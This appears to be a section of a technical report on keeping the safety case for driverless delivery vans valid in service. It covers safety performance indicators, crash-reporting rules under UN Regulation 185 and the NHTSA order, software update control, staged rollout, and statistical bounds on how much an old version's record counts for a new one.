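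The Commission used the area under the curve to report how well each indicator distinguishes crashes from normal driving. The curve plots the share of crashes that an indicator flags against the share of normal driving that it flags by mistake, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1. Distance headway scored 0.883 and time-to-collision 0.832.

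Those scores are good, but most warnings could still be false, because an area of 0.883 does not mean that 88% of warnings are correct. An indicator with that area might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, the company would get about 25,000 flags for every crash flagged, too many to investigate. The company could still compare one month's total with the next, which is how SPIs are normally used. The scores also do not measure how early a warning comes, or whether a fleet with more short gaps goes on to have more crashes.

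Results from human drivers may not carry over to the vans. A short gap is dangerous for people partly because they look away and react slowly, so a van that never looks away may be safe at a distance that would be reckless for a person. But the vans also have faults that people rarely have. If the software fails to detect a cyclist, it records no gap, and the indicator shows no problem even just before a collision. Developers can also program a van to keep a longer gap, which improves the figure without making the van any better at detecting cyclists beside it.

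The parcel company can test an indicator on its own fleet by checking whether minor collisions later happen more often at junctions with many close passes. It will need at least a year of data, and until then it should treat the indicator as a plausible guess.

### Updating confidence with subjective logic

Checking data against a threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, but engineers may also want to know how much a month of good or bad data should change their confidence in a claim. In 2015 Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which engineers update with operational data throughout a system's life. Herd and colleagues have worked out one way to calculate the change in confidence.

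They use subjective logic, in which an opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against, the opinion is

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Uncertainty is one when there are no observations, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates, whether or not that evidence is favourable. The researchers tested the method on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. Before deployment, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of less than 0.001. They then added some uncertainty because a test dataset may not resemble conditions on the road.

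In use, a monitor examines ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within range. The method forms a new opinion from each set of ten frames and combines it with the existing opinion. It first adds the new evidence to the old, then applies a penalty that moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations.

Suppose the vans' case includes a claim about detecting cyclists, based on 94 good observations and four bad ones. Ten new observations then include two violations. The example assumes the simplest penalty, which removes a share of belief equal to the disbelief in the new opinion, here 2/12.

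| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing opinion (94 good, 4 bad) | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| After adding 8 good and 2 bad | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| After the penalty | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Ten good observations would have raised belief in the claim by only half a percentage point. After the penalty, it takes 31 sets of ten good observations to restore belief to its earlier level. The researchers deliberately depart from Bayesian inference to create this imbalance because they regard a violation as an urgent signal and an uneventful period as weak evidence.

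However, the resulting belief is not a probability, so the company cannot use 0.77 in place of θ in the calculation for fatal crashes. The starting belief of 0.956 is also a problem, because it is almost exactly the share of cones that the detector found, whatever share the claim requires. The same test results would strongly support a claim that the detector finds 90% of cones and refute a claim that it finds 99%, but the formula gives both claims the same belief.

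The experiment also took place in a simulator, where the monitor knew the position of every cone and so could count the missed ones, which a real van cannot do. The method assumes that sets of frames are independent, but a cone hidden behind a lorry may stay hidden through several sets and incur the penalty each time. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that choosing thresholds may take extensive tuning. Their method seems most useful for ranking claims by how much attention they need.

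### What happens to the argument after a violation

Loba and colleagues have proposed a life cycle for safety arguments that continues after release. In the "baselining" phase, engineers prepare a general pattern of argument. In "evolution", they adapt it to a particular vehicle and its surroundings, and in "continuous maintenance", they compare it with field data and with new laws, standards and safety mechanisms. When a safety performance indicator (SPI) is violated, engineers investigate the cause, which can lead to three kinds of change.

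One example is a driverless lorry whose operational design domain (ODD) excludes heavy snow. The argument includes the claim that the lorry correctly detects snowfall, and the safety performance indicator (SPI) is the share of snowfalls that it misses. If this share exceeds its threshold, the engineers may find that the threshold rested on a poor assumption and recalculate it. If they instead find that the lorry is driving in snow it cannot handle, they have to narrow the ODD or change the sensors, and rewrite that part of the argument. If the general argument pattern lacked a necessary claim, they also add it to the pattern so that future projects do not omit it too.

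Loba and colleagues expect many violations early in commercial service and say that not all of them will require a new argument. That is realistic, but changing a threshold is much cheaper than changing a sensor, so a company under pressure will find reasons to prefer it. The parcel company could require written approval from someone outside the project before anyone relaxes a threshold, and publish how many times this happens.

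They also hold that a deployed vehicle should never be without a valid argument, but no monitoring can guarantee this. If false stops rose by 20%, the vans' case would contain a false claim for about three months on average before the main alarm sounded. The lorry example illustrates the process on a small part of an argument, and the approach has not yet been shown to work on a fleet.

### How much of this to automate

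Software can count stops, compare totals with thresholds and recalculate confidence every night. It can also block software updates. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes systems that turn legal and safety requirements into machine-readable rules and reject an update that fails them. Such a rule could keep version 5.4 off the vans if version 5.3 had crossed a threshold.

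People may stop reading an automatically updated safety case because a screen shows that it is up to date. The team behind the Nimrod's safety case treated it as paperwork even though they had to write it by hand. An automated case is even easier to ignore, and it can only update the claims that somebody thought to include. For example, nobody could tell from the indicators in the vans' table that the vans block fire hydrants.

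Too many alarms have a similar effect. If the company has 200 indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month, staff will investigate two false alarms a month on average. With 2,000 indicators, they will face 20 and probably start closing them unread. Herd and colleagues suggest acting only when a fall in confidence lasts for a set period, which reduces false alarms but delays the response to real problems.

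Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of AI systems in use and found that technical monitoring is rarely connected to human accountability and evidence of compliance. Many of the studies offer designs or prototypes, but few test them in realistic conditions over time. The review covers AI in many industries, so it has little on vehicles, and its two screeners often disagreed at first about which studies to include. Still, there is little evidence that automated assurance works over several years.

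A sensible division is to let software tighten restrictions on the service but require a person to relax them. For example, software could bar the vans from a junction after too many close passes, but only a named engineer could reopen it. To check that reviewers are still reading the case, the company could plant an obvious error in a copy twice a year, such as a test report for the wrong camera, and see whether they find it.

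### Reporting under UN Regulation 185

The public can't see a company's internal alarms, so regulators require reports. Regulation 185, the UN's new regulation on automated driving systems, covers goods vehicles as well as cars and buses, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so it would apply to the vans. The UN's vehicle forum voted for it in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. The UN sent the text to member countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026).

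According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system (its audited processes for controlling risk), and in-service monitoring and reporting (ISMR). Under ISMR, the manufacturer must monitor deployed vehicles and report safety-relevant occurrences to an authority. If monitoring is weak, an approval under these rules loses much of its value.

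Connected Automated Driving explains that manufacturers must report "critical" and "significant" occurrences. Draft guidance provides reporting templates and thresholds for classing an occurrence as critical. One criterion is delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during a crash, which indicates how severe the impact was. The drafters also prepared a template for short-term reports, so that an authority can learn of an occurrence without waiting for a summary of the manufacturer's longer-term data.

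Besides crashes, reportable occurrences include maintenance and repair problems, and performance that poses an unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to explain unreasonable risk partly as performance "beyond expected variability or acceptable degradation". Under that wording, whether performance counts as an unreasonable risk depends heavily on what the manufacturer expected. A month with 140 false stops is plainly abnormal if the parcel company's developer sets its alarm at 105, but looks like ordinary variation if it sets the alarm at 150. The authority should therefore examine the thresholds before the vans enter service, since a loose threshold could reduce the number of both alarms and reports.

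Other proposals would make the guidance less demanding. One, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would turn a list of maintenance problems that manufacturers are "expected" to report into a list of examples. It would also remove from the list hardware that does not meet its safety specifications, and add failure to follow the manufacturer's repair instructions. The European Commission proposed deleting the word "expected" from another passage so that the guidance would not appear to create an obligation. The deletion makes legal sense because guidance cannot add duties to a regulation, but it leaves manufacturers more discretion.

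In October 2026 the United Kingdom listed problems in the text of the regulation: the definition of a critical occurrence was logically inconsistent, some units were undefined, and the templates differed in how they described the damaged part of a vehicle. As a result, two manufacturers could report identical crashes differently. The European Commission has proposed objective, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence and a requirement for leading SPIs. It also wants an explicit route from a finding to corrective action and a review of the vehicle's approval. Without that route, an authority could receive a good report and not act on it.

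### The American crash-reporting order

NHTSA, the American road safety agency, has required crash reports since 2021 under a standing general order. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and is due to expire in April 2028, three years after it was issued. It applies only to companies that NHTSA has named, and there were 106 of these in May 2026.

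A company must report a crash on a public road if its automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The report is due within five days of the company receiving notice if the crash kills someone, sends someone to hospital for treatment, sets off an airbag, leaves a vehicle needing a tow, or involves striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Reports of other crashes are due by the 15th of the following month. If the company learns something materially new about a crash subject to the five-day deadline, it must send an update by the 15th of the month after it learns this.

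For the vans, the rules would work like this, assuming that nobody is hurt unless the table mentions it and every vehicle can drive away:

| Event | Report |
|---|---|
| A van knocks over a cyclist, who has a cut knee | Within five days |
| A car runs into a stationary van and causes $1,500 of damage | Monthly |
| A van scrapes a parked car and causes $600 of damage | Monthly |
| A car runs into a stationary van and causes $600 of damage | None |
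| A van stops for no reason and a cyclist swerves around it | None |
| A van blocks a fire engine for 40 minutes | None |

The 2025 amendment removed the requirement to report crashes like the $600 collision with a stationary van. NHTSA added the $1,000 threshold to filter out minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary one. But a false emergency stop is likely to cause this kind of light collision from behind. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to such crashes and points out that companies must still report the severe ones. Those reports help little with the vans' first SPI, because most of the early evidence would come from minor collisions.

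In other respects the order is broad. A van counts as involved in a crash if its braking or steering allegedly contributed, even if it touched nothing. A company has notice of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story, and may not wait to verify the facts. The penalty for failing to report is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Companies may ask NHTSA for confidentiality on only three items: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was within its ODD, and the written account of the crash. These are among the items an outside engineer would most want to see.

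NHTSA left the order unchanged in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026). Commenters had asked it to collect near misses and mileage and to verify reports independently. NHTSA replied that these changes would burden companies and that verification would delay the reports. It also said that the order serves as an early warning of defects, not as a way to compare companies. NHTSA can demand mileage and other details when it investigates. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will reopen these questions.

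NHTSA's position makes sense for finding a defect, since one well-described crash may be enough to start an investigation, but it is much weaker for noticing a gradual decline. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 incidents involving automated driving systems in NHTSA's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. The vehicles also drove much further in 2025, so the 90% increase may not mean that they drove worse. Waymo reached 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and 200 million seven months later. The reporting rules also changed halfway through 2025, so the two totals are not strictly comparable.

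### Finding the reports that are missing

A company can report only the incidents it notices, so a fleet with good sensors and staff who review every jolt will file more reports than a less carefully monitored fleet with the same number of crashes. According to the incident-monitoring paper, Waymo filed 68% of the reports to NHTSA but drove only about 49% of the miles counted by an industry association as of May 2025. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Waymo filed about twice as many reports per mile as all the other companies combined. Waymo might crash more often, drive on busier streets or report more thoroughly, and the figures don't show which. The two percentages may also cover different companies and periods.

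NHTSA warns that the totals in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes because several companies may report the same crash with different details. To find missing reports, it compares company reports with police reports, news stories and complaints from the public.

The parcel company can use a similar comparison to estimate how many collisions are missing from its log. Suppose the log contains 90 collisions in a year, while police and insurers know of 40, of which 36 are in the log. The log includes 90% of the collisions known to police and insurers, which suggests that the true total is about 100 and that ten are missing. This assumes that every collision is equally likely to be logged. The log probably includes more of the serious collisions that also reach the police, so more than ten are likely to be missing.

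## Changing the system without losing the assurance

A company that discovers unlogged collisions or a rise in false stops will usually have to change its vans, and every change weakens some of the evidence that they are dependable. IEC 62853 deals with this through change accommodation, which means modifying a system when its aims, surroundings or actual performance have changed so much that the stakeholders must agree on it again. Night deliveries would need a new agreement because the cyclists and the fire service agreed to a service that ends at 10 p.m., but fitting a new tyre of the same model would not.

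Many changes come from outside the company. IEC notes that an open system can change in "spontaneous and uncoordinated" ways when its parts belong to different authorities. For example, if the city removes the cycle lane from the ring road, an assumption in the vans' assurance case becomes false even though their software hasn't changed.

### Noticing and classifying a change

The company's release records show its own changes, but it has to look for changes made by others. It can subscribe to the city's roadworks notices, have each van report the software version in every camera at start-up, and ask a named person to read new laws and security warnings. The alarms described in the previous section will detect some of the other changes. Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend regular reviews of hazard logs and incident reports to check whether earlier assumptions about frequency still hold.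 For example, a new bicycle-hire scheme could double how often the vans meet cyclists without setting off an alarm.

Classifying the change helps the company decide who should examine it and what to test first:

| Kind of change | Example | What it puts in doubt | Evidence to redo first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The developer corrects the route planner | Where the vans drive and stop | Tests of the planner and of everything that uses its routes |
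| Model retraining | The cyclist detector learns from 50,000 new images | Every claim that depends on detection | All recorded detection tests, then road trials |
| Hardware | The camera maker changes the lens | Image quality, and the relevance of images from the old lens | Camera tests and detector tests with new images |
| ODD | Deliveries extend to a hilly district | Braking distances and the list of situations | Simulation and supervised trials in the district |
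| Law | The city bans stopping in bus lanes | The plan for safe stops | Drills with the new stopping places |
| Threats | Researchers publish a way to forge commands to the vans | The claim that only staff can command a van | Security tests |
| Purpose | The company starts to carry urgent medicines | The view that customers can wait | The agreed limits on delay and the failure response plan |

### Tracing the effects and renewing the agreement

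If the city removes the cycle lane, an engineer has to look up the claims that relied on it, such as the limit of four injured cyclists per 10 million miles, and also check things outside the diagram. The simulator that the developer used to predict 40 close passes a month still contains the lane.

Loba and colleagues name three ways of editing an argument. Engineers can fill in a general claim with specifics (instantiation), remove parts that no longer apply (elimination), or add missing parts (extension). Here the engineers would remove the assumption about the lane and add a claim that the vans can safely share a lane with cyclists.

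Some of the old evidence still applies. Report TR-114 still shows that a turning van waited for a dummy cyclist on a dry track, but it provides little evidence of how a van would follow a real cyclist who swerves around a pothole. The company would need new simulations and supervised trials on the ring road. Bloomfield and colleagues advise working out what evidence a change will need before the change is made, because a team may have to adapt its tools to collect that evidence.

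The cycling group accepted the old limit when its members had their own lane, so the company has to return to the group with its new estimate of the risk. They might agree on a lower speed, a wider passing distance or a different route. Until they do, the vans should stay off the ring road.

### Why a retrained model is hard to check

With conventional software, engineers can often show that a change to the route planner cannot affect the brakes, so the evidence about the brakes remains valid. A neural network has no such separation, because it uses a large share of its millions of numerical weights to process every image. If the developer retrains the detector to recognise bicycle trailers, many weights shift slightly, and the detector may stop recognising a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat.

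Reading the source code does not help much. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* explains that the design of such a system determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A change can also affect parts of the system that nobody modified. If the planning software was tuned to a detector that noticed cyclists late, a detector that notices them earlier may make the vans brake more often.

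An update can improve a system's overall score while making it worse in some cases. Suppose the old detector misses 100 of 10,000 recorded cyclists and the new one misses 80. The new detector may have found 70 of the cyclists that the old one missed, but missed 50 that the old one found. If most of those 50 are children on small bicycles, the update has moved the risk from one group of cyclists to another. The developer should therefore examine every newly missed cyclist as well as the total.

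### Regression suites, shadow running and staged rollout

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that engineers repeat on each new version to check that it still does what the old one did. For the vans, it might contain 20,000 recorded scenes, including every past collision and close pass. The suite is cheap to run, repeatable, and protects well against the return of known faults, but it cannot reveal a failure in a scene that nobody recorded. Developers who see the results every month also start to design for the suite, so the scores improve faster than the driving. Keeping part of the suite secret from them reduces this problem.

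In shadow running, the old version drives the van while the new version receives live data from the van's sensors and decides what it would do. Engineers then examine the cases where the two versions disagree. A month of shadow running on every van would cover about 833,000 miles of current traffic. If the versions disagree once every 100 miles and each case takes five minutes to review, engineers would need about 700 hours to review them all, so software would have to select the important cases.

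Shadow running also cannot show what the new version's decisions would have led to, because the old version is in control. Suppose the new version would have pulled out in front of a bus, but the old version waited. The recording cannot show whether the bus driver would have braked. Comparing the two versions will not reveal a cyclist whom both miss, either.

Staged rollout puts the new version in control of a few vans, then more. Ten vans cover about 9,600 miles a week. A fault that occurs once every 100,000 miles has only a 9% chance of appearing in that time. Another week with 50 vans raises the chance to only 44%. A small first stage limits the harm from an obvious mistake but provides little evidence about rare ones. It also cannot show what happens when 200 vans need help at the same time. The ten vans should include some on the hardest routes, because results from easy routes would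 not show whether the new version can handle hard ones.

In the staged deployment that Salako and Muhammad describe, the company drives the distance set for each stage only if the assessor's cautious lower limit on the chance of completing it without a failure is high enough. This is easier to justify than promoting every version after a week.

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a phased release leaves several versions on the road together, so the company must also check how they interact. If version 5.2 gives way in a narrow street by stopping and version 5.3 by reversing, two vans may each wait for the other or both start to move.

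Waiting is also risky. If a fault in the current version injures one cyclist a month on average, we can expect about 0.7 injuries during a three-week rollout. Suppose releasing the correction to the whole fleet at once carries a 5% chance of a new fault that injures four people before anyone stops it. That is 0.2 injuries on average, so the faster release looks better. Banning the dangerous turn for three weeks and releasing the correction slowly may be better still, but the company can do this only if it can restrict the vans without changing their software.

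### Watching the new version and keeping a way back

After the release, engineers should check whether the change had its intended effect and whether it caused new problems. Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses illegally in Austin after an update meant to prevent it. Before the release, the company should write down how many fewer close passes it expects, so that a disappointing result is hard to explain away.

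It also needs a quick way to return to the old version, which means keeping that version, its maps and its settings together, and practising the return. The old version may stop working if the camera maker has changed its image format or the new version has altered stored data. It may also no longer comply with the law, or contain a security flaw that attackers now know about. In those cases the fallback is to restrict the service or park the vans.

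Returning to an earlier software version does not restore the earlier operating conditions. If the city has since removed the cycle lane, version 5.2 has as little evidence to support its use on the ring road as version 5.3.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Safety engineers disagree about how much evidence from an old version counts for a new one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, a general standard on the safety of electronic systems, accepts evidence from past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. They find this too strict. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to decide how relevant.

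An assessor can start by estimating how likely the new system is to be no worse than the old one. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated what follows from that estimate. They extended conservative Bayesian inference from one system to two. This method uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs.

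Their calculations suit a system that acts only on demand, such as the radar that blocks a van's turn while something is alongside. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old radar fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and the developer then replaces its software. The table gives the worst-case average probability that the new radar fails on a demand, depending on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one and how many tests it has passed without a failure. The 50% column and the 99% figure for no tests come from applying the same formulas to further cases.

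| Tests passed | 50% confident | 90% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 11% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.51% | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 0.129% | 0.104% | 0.101% |
| 10,000 | 0.103% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

Without tests, even 90% confidence supports very little, because the remaining 10% allows for a radar that fails every time. Ten successful tests nearly rule out such a radar, and after 1,000 the assessor's initial confidence hardly matters. As in the earlier road-miles calculation, no number of tests can bring the figure below the limit set by the assessor's starting belief, here 0.1%. The limit disappears if the assessor has grounds for thinking that the old radar may have no faults. With 50% confidence that it has none and 90% confidence in the replacement, 10,000 tests bring the figure down to about 0.004%. This is a good reason to keep safety monitors simple enough to verify.

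Littlewood and colleagues also warn that applying the whole range of beliefs about the old system, unchanged, to the new one can make an assessor too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be better. This is because an improvement may turn a very bad system, which tests would quickly expose, into a moderately bad one that passes them.

### How much of the earlier 10 million miles still counts

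The calculation for the whole fleet of vans uses miles instead of tests. Suppose the developer had kept version 5.2 unchanged for a year, and the fleet drove 10 million miles without injuring a cyclist. The company then installs version 6.0 and wants 95% confidence that it also meets the limit of four injured cyclists per 10 million miles.

Zhao and colleagues derived a formula for this situation. It uses *a* miles on the old version and *b* on the new one, all without an injury. The limit is *p*, the stricter engineering goal is *ε*, and the assessor has confidence *θ* that the old version meets the goal and *φ* that the new version is no worse. If *φ* is greater than 1 − *θ*, confidence in the new version is at least

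G / (G + H + K), where

G = (φ + θ − 1)e^(−ε(a + b))

H = (1 − θ)e^(−p(a + b))

K = (1 − φ)e^(−pb)

G is the case where both versions only just meet the goal. In H, both are slightly worse than the limit. In K, the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than the limit. The formula here leaves out a tiny term for accidents that no software could prevent. Miles driven by the old version reduce H but do not appear in K, so however long that version drove safely, its record cannot remove the doubt that the update made the system less safe.

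For the vans, let the goal be ten times stricter than the limit and *θ* be 0.9. The new version would then need this many miles without injuring a cyclist:

| Confidence that version 6.0 is no worse | Without the old 10 million miles | With the old 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 million | none |
| 99% | 2.4 million | none |
| 95% | 3.4 million | 1.5 million |
| 90% | 4.3 million | 3.6 million |
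| 80% | 5.8 million | 5.8 million |

If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, every old mile counts in full. If the assessor is 95% confident, the 10 million old miles count as nearly 2 million new ones. At 90% they count as less than 1 million, and at 80% they count for nothing. The old record helps more if the assessor began with doubts about version 5.2. With *θ* at 0.5 and *φ* at 95%, it reduces the requirement from 8.7 million miles to 3.7 million.

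The company might do better to ignore the old version. If it can directly justify 90% confidence that version 6.0 meets the goal, it needs only 2.1 million miles, fewer than the 3.6 million in the table. Zhao and colleagues call a similar result an apparent paradox. The two calculations start from different beliefs, one about the new version itself and the other about the old version and how the new one compares with it. Salako and colleagues stress that an assessor must choose between such beliefs based on the evidence. They call it unethical and dangerous to choose whichever gives the most favourable result.

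A longer record for the old version can even increase the mileage required of the new one. If version 5.2 had driven 100 million miles without injuring a cyclist, the requirement at 95% confidence would rise from 1.5 million miles to about 11 million. Such a record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, but the assessor has assumed nothing that rules out a poor replacement. An assessor who finds this result absurd holds some further belief about the two versions, such as that they share most of their design, and should state and defend it.

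For fatal crashes, 10 million miles make little difference, because the vans needed 69 million in the earlier calculation. They still need 59 million if the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, and 70 million if the assessor has a 1% doubt. In Zhao and colleagues' own example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, about 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if 80% sure.

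The argument therefore depends on *φ*, which Salako and colleagues suggest basing on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. If two of the developer's last 36 releases increased the rate of close passes, 94% would be a reasonable starting figure, though some harmful releases may have gone unnoticed. A correction to a known fault deserves fairly high confidence, but these corrections sometimes introduce new faults. Adding an independent safety monitor deserves more confidence, because the monitor should only remove failures.

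At 94%, version 6.0 would need more than two months of driving, but the developer will replace it after one. Doubt also accumulates with each release. If each release has an independent 95% chance of being no worse than the one before, the chance that 12 consecutive releases meet that standard is only 54%. The developer could release new driving software every three months and issue only urgent corrections in between. That would give each version about 2.5 million miles.

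The same reasoning applies when the surroundings change but the software does not. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* considers a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, which supports 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. On the paper's assumptions, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and beyond a certain point more winter evidence adds almost nothing. The paper leaves to future work the case where software and surroundings change together, which the vans face every month.

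### Letting work proceed only with its evidence

A company in a hurry may release software before the evidence for it is complete. The DEOS life cycle model, one of two examples in an annex to IEC 62853, prevents this. TIGARS describes a formal version of the model, a Petri net in which work moves forward only with its evidence attached. For example, a retrained cyclist detector cannot enter road trials until the developer has supplied the regression results and the responsible manager's approval. A workflow program checks both, then sends a work request to the trial team.

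The formal model allows several pieces of work to proceed at once, which is useful after a failure. If a van hits a cyclist, for example, one team can restore a restricted service while another develops a permanent correction, and each has its own conditions to meet. TIGARS says that automation is not the model's main purpose. Writing the rules precisely lets the stakeholders examine and agree on them before anyone is under pressure to make an exception. The rules cannot guarantee good evidence, however, because a program can check that the regression results are attached but not whether the test suite should have included bicycle trailers.

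Adelard's adaptation template, one of the set that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote, sets out what a company should argue about its changes. It divides the claim that a system will stay safe into three:

- The changes that the stakeholders have agreed on are adequate.
- The company will make and deploy those changes correctly.
- The company's arrangements for handling change are adequate.

The last claim covers immediate events such as attacks and broken parts, medium-term ones such as security updates, and slow ones such as new laws. It also covers retiring the vans at the end of the system's life. The arrangements for handling these events must be able to change, and so must the process for changing them. The template includes no further levels, which is sensible because the parcel company would gain little from them.

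The template separates learned components from conventional ones and assumes that normal engineering processes are adequate for the conventional ones. That assumption needs care in a van where the two are closely connected. The template lists several defeaters for learned components. Engineers may be unable to trace a change to a requirement, define tests for it, or get the updated system certified, and changes may come too often for the process to handle. The template mostly suggests further testing, limited deployment and safety monitors, which reduce the doubt but do not remove it, and it leaves one unresolved defeater visible in the finished argument.

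### Agreeing on changes in advance

Reviewing every monthly update in full would delay useful corrections, but without any review the product would soon differ from the one the regulator approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore allows makers of medical devices to use predetermined change control plans. If the FDA authorises a device together with its plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

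The guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks, including their combined effect. A similar plan for the vans might let the developer retrain the cyclist detector every three months with the same cameras and ODD. The protocol could require the new detector to find 99% of cyclists at 40 yards, and at least 97% of every group the parties have listed, such as children and cyclists with trailers. A version that failed would not be released. Night deliveries would fall outside the plan and need a new agreement.

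Plans like this have to prevent gradual decline. If the developer may release any detector that misses at most 0.1 percentage points more cyclists than the previous one, 12 successive releases could raise the share of missed cyclists from 1% to 2.2%. The American law addresses a similar problem when a manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one. The manufacturer must compare its device with the version that the FDA cleared or approved, not a version changed later under a plan. The parcel company could likewise compare every release with a fixed baseline.

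The FDA was authorising such plans before the guidance was final, including one in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. Most AI-enabled devices on the American market arrived without a plan, so experience with these plans is still limited. Public approval documents can show that a plan exists, but not whether devices became safer under it.

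Vehicle regulators have concentrated on how manufacturers manage software updates. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, requires a manufacturer to have a software update management system, which an authority must assess at least every three years. For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, identify the vehicle systems it may affect, and determine whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If so, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update. An identification number links the approved systems to their software, so an inspector can find out which software a vehicle should be running.

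The regulation also requires that a vehicle have enough power to complete an update and that, if the update fails, it return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This protects against a van that stops working halfway through an installation, but not against a version that installs correctly and drives worse. ISO 24089, published in 2023, has more detailed requirements for organising updates, preparing the software packages and managing their release to a fleet, but it does not set a standard of driving either.

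Regulation 156 also relies on the manufacturer's first judgement about what an update affects. That is reasonable for a new radio menu, but the manufacturer will often have to conclude that a retrained detector might affect anything the vehicle does. The developer and the authority therefore need to agree beforehand which test results will be sufficient.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change to a system already on the market is substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A change to the purpose for which the system was assessed also counts. If another company makes the modification, it takes over the provider's duties. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider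 specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

This resembles the FDA's approach, since planning a change in advance can avoid a new assessment. But the FDA reviews the plan, while the AI Act lets the providers of many high-risk systems carry out their own assessments. A provider that describes its future changes broadly enough might rarely have to repeat its assessment. These provisions mostly wouldn't apply to the vans, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle legislation, where lawmakers are meant to take the Act's requirements into account.

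## Having the assurance judged: audit, approval and withdrawal

Someone outside the company has to decide whether its safety case, plans for failure and way of handling changes are good enough. For the vans, this might be a government approval authority, an independent assessor under UL 4600, or an insurer. The approval authority has the most power because it can keep the vans off the road.

### What an assessor examines

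An assessor can look at the organisation, the argument and the vehicle. In an audit of the safety management system (SMS), the assessor interviews the developer's staff and checks whether they follow their own procedures. In a review of the safety case, the assessor traces chosen claims down to their evidence. Tests show whether the van behaves as the documents describe. All three checks are needed, because a well-run developer can still misjudge cyclists, and a van can pass every test even if its developer would not notice the next version driving worse.

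The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU rule for approving fully automated vehicles, requires the authority to use spot checks to establish that the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and that the manufacturer did what the documents describe. The authority follows the hazard analysis from possible hazards to the design and back. During tests, it simulates a fault in an individual unit and observes how the vehicle reacts. It also tests difficult situations, such as an object that is hard to detect or a remote operator who is absent.

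The manufacturer may keep its confidential analyses on its own premises, but the authority can read them there. The analyses and the main documents must remain available for ten years after production ends, so someone investigating a collision five years after that date can read the same documents the assessor did.

No authority can check everything. Suppose the vans' case contains 2,000 links between a claim and a piece of evidence, and one link in 20 is faulty, perhaps because a test report covers an older camera. An assessor who checks 20 links at random has a 64% chance of finding a faulty one, and needs to check 59 to raise the chance to 95%. The check proves very little if the developer suggests which links to look at. The assessor should also check every link on which somebody's life depends, whether or not it is in the random sample.

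Auditors can easily confirm that a procedure exists without finding out whether it works. GlobalAutoRegs summarises two July 2026 proposals that would move the guidance on the UN's new rules towards this kind of check. The first replaces an expectation that manufacturers actively develop competence through structured training with a check that training plans exist and are maintained. The second removes the word "effective" from a passage on "effective communication channels". An auditor who followed the new wording literally could pass a developer whose engineers never read safety alerts. A better check is to pick one alert from last month and ask three people who should have received it what they did about it.

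### Questions to ask, and signs of a weak case

| Question for the vans' developer | A good answer | Sign of a weak case |
|---|---|---|
| Which version does the case cover? | The one that every van reported at start-up today | The developer has already replaced the version in the case |
| What result would make you stop the vans? | A number, and the name of the person who would act on it | Nobody can name any result short of a death |
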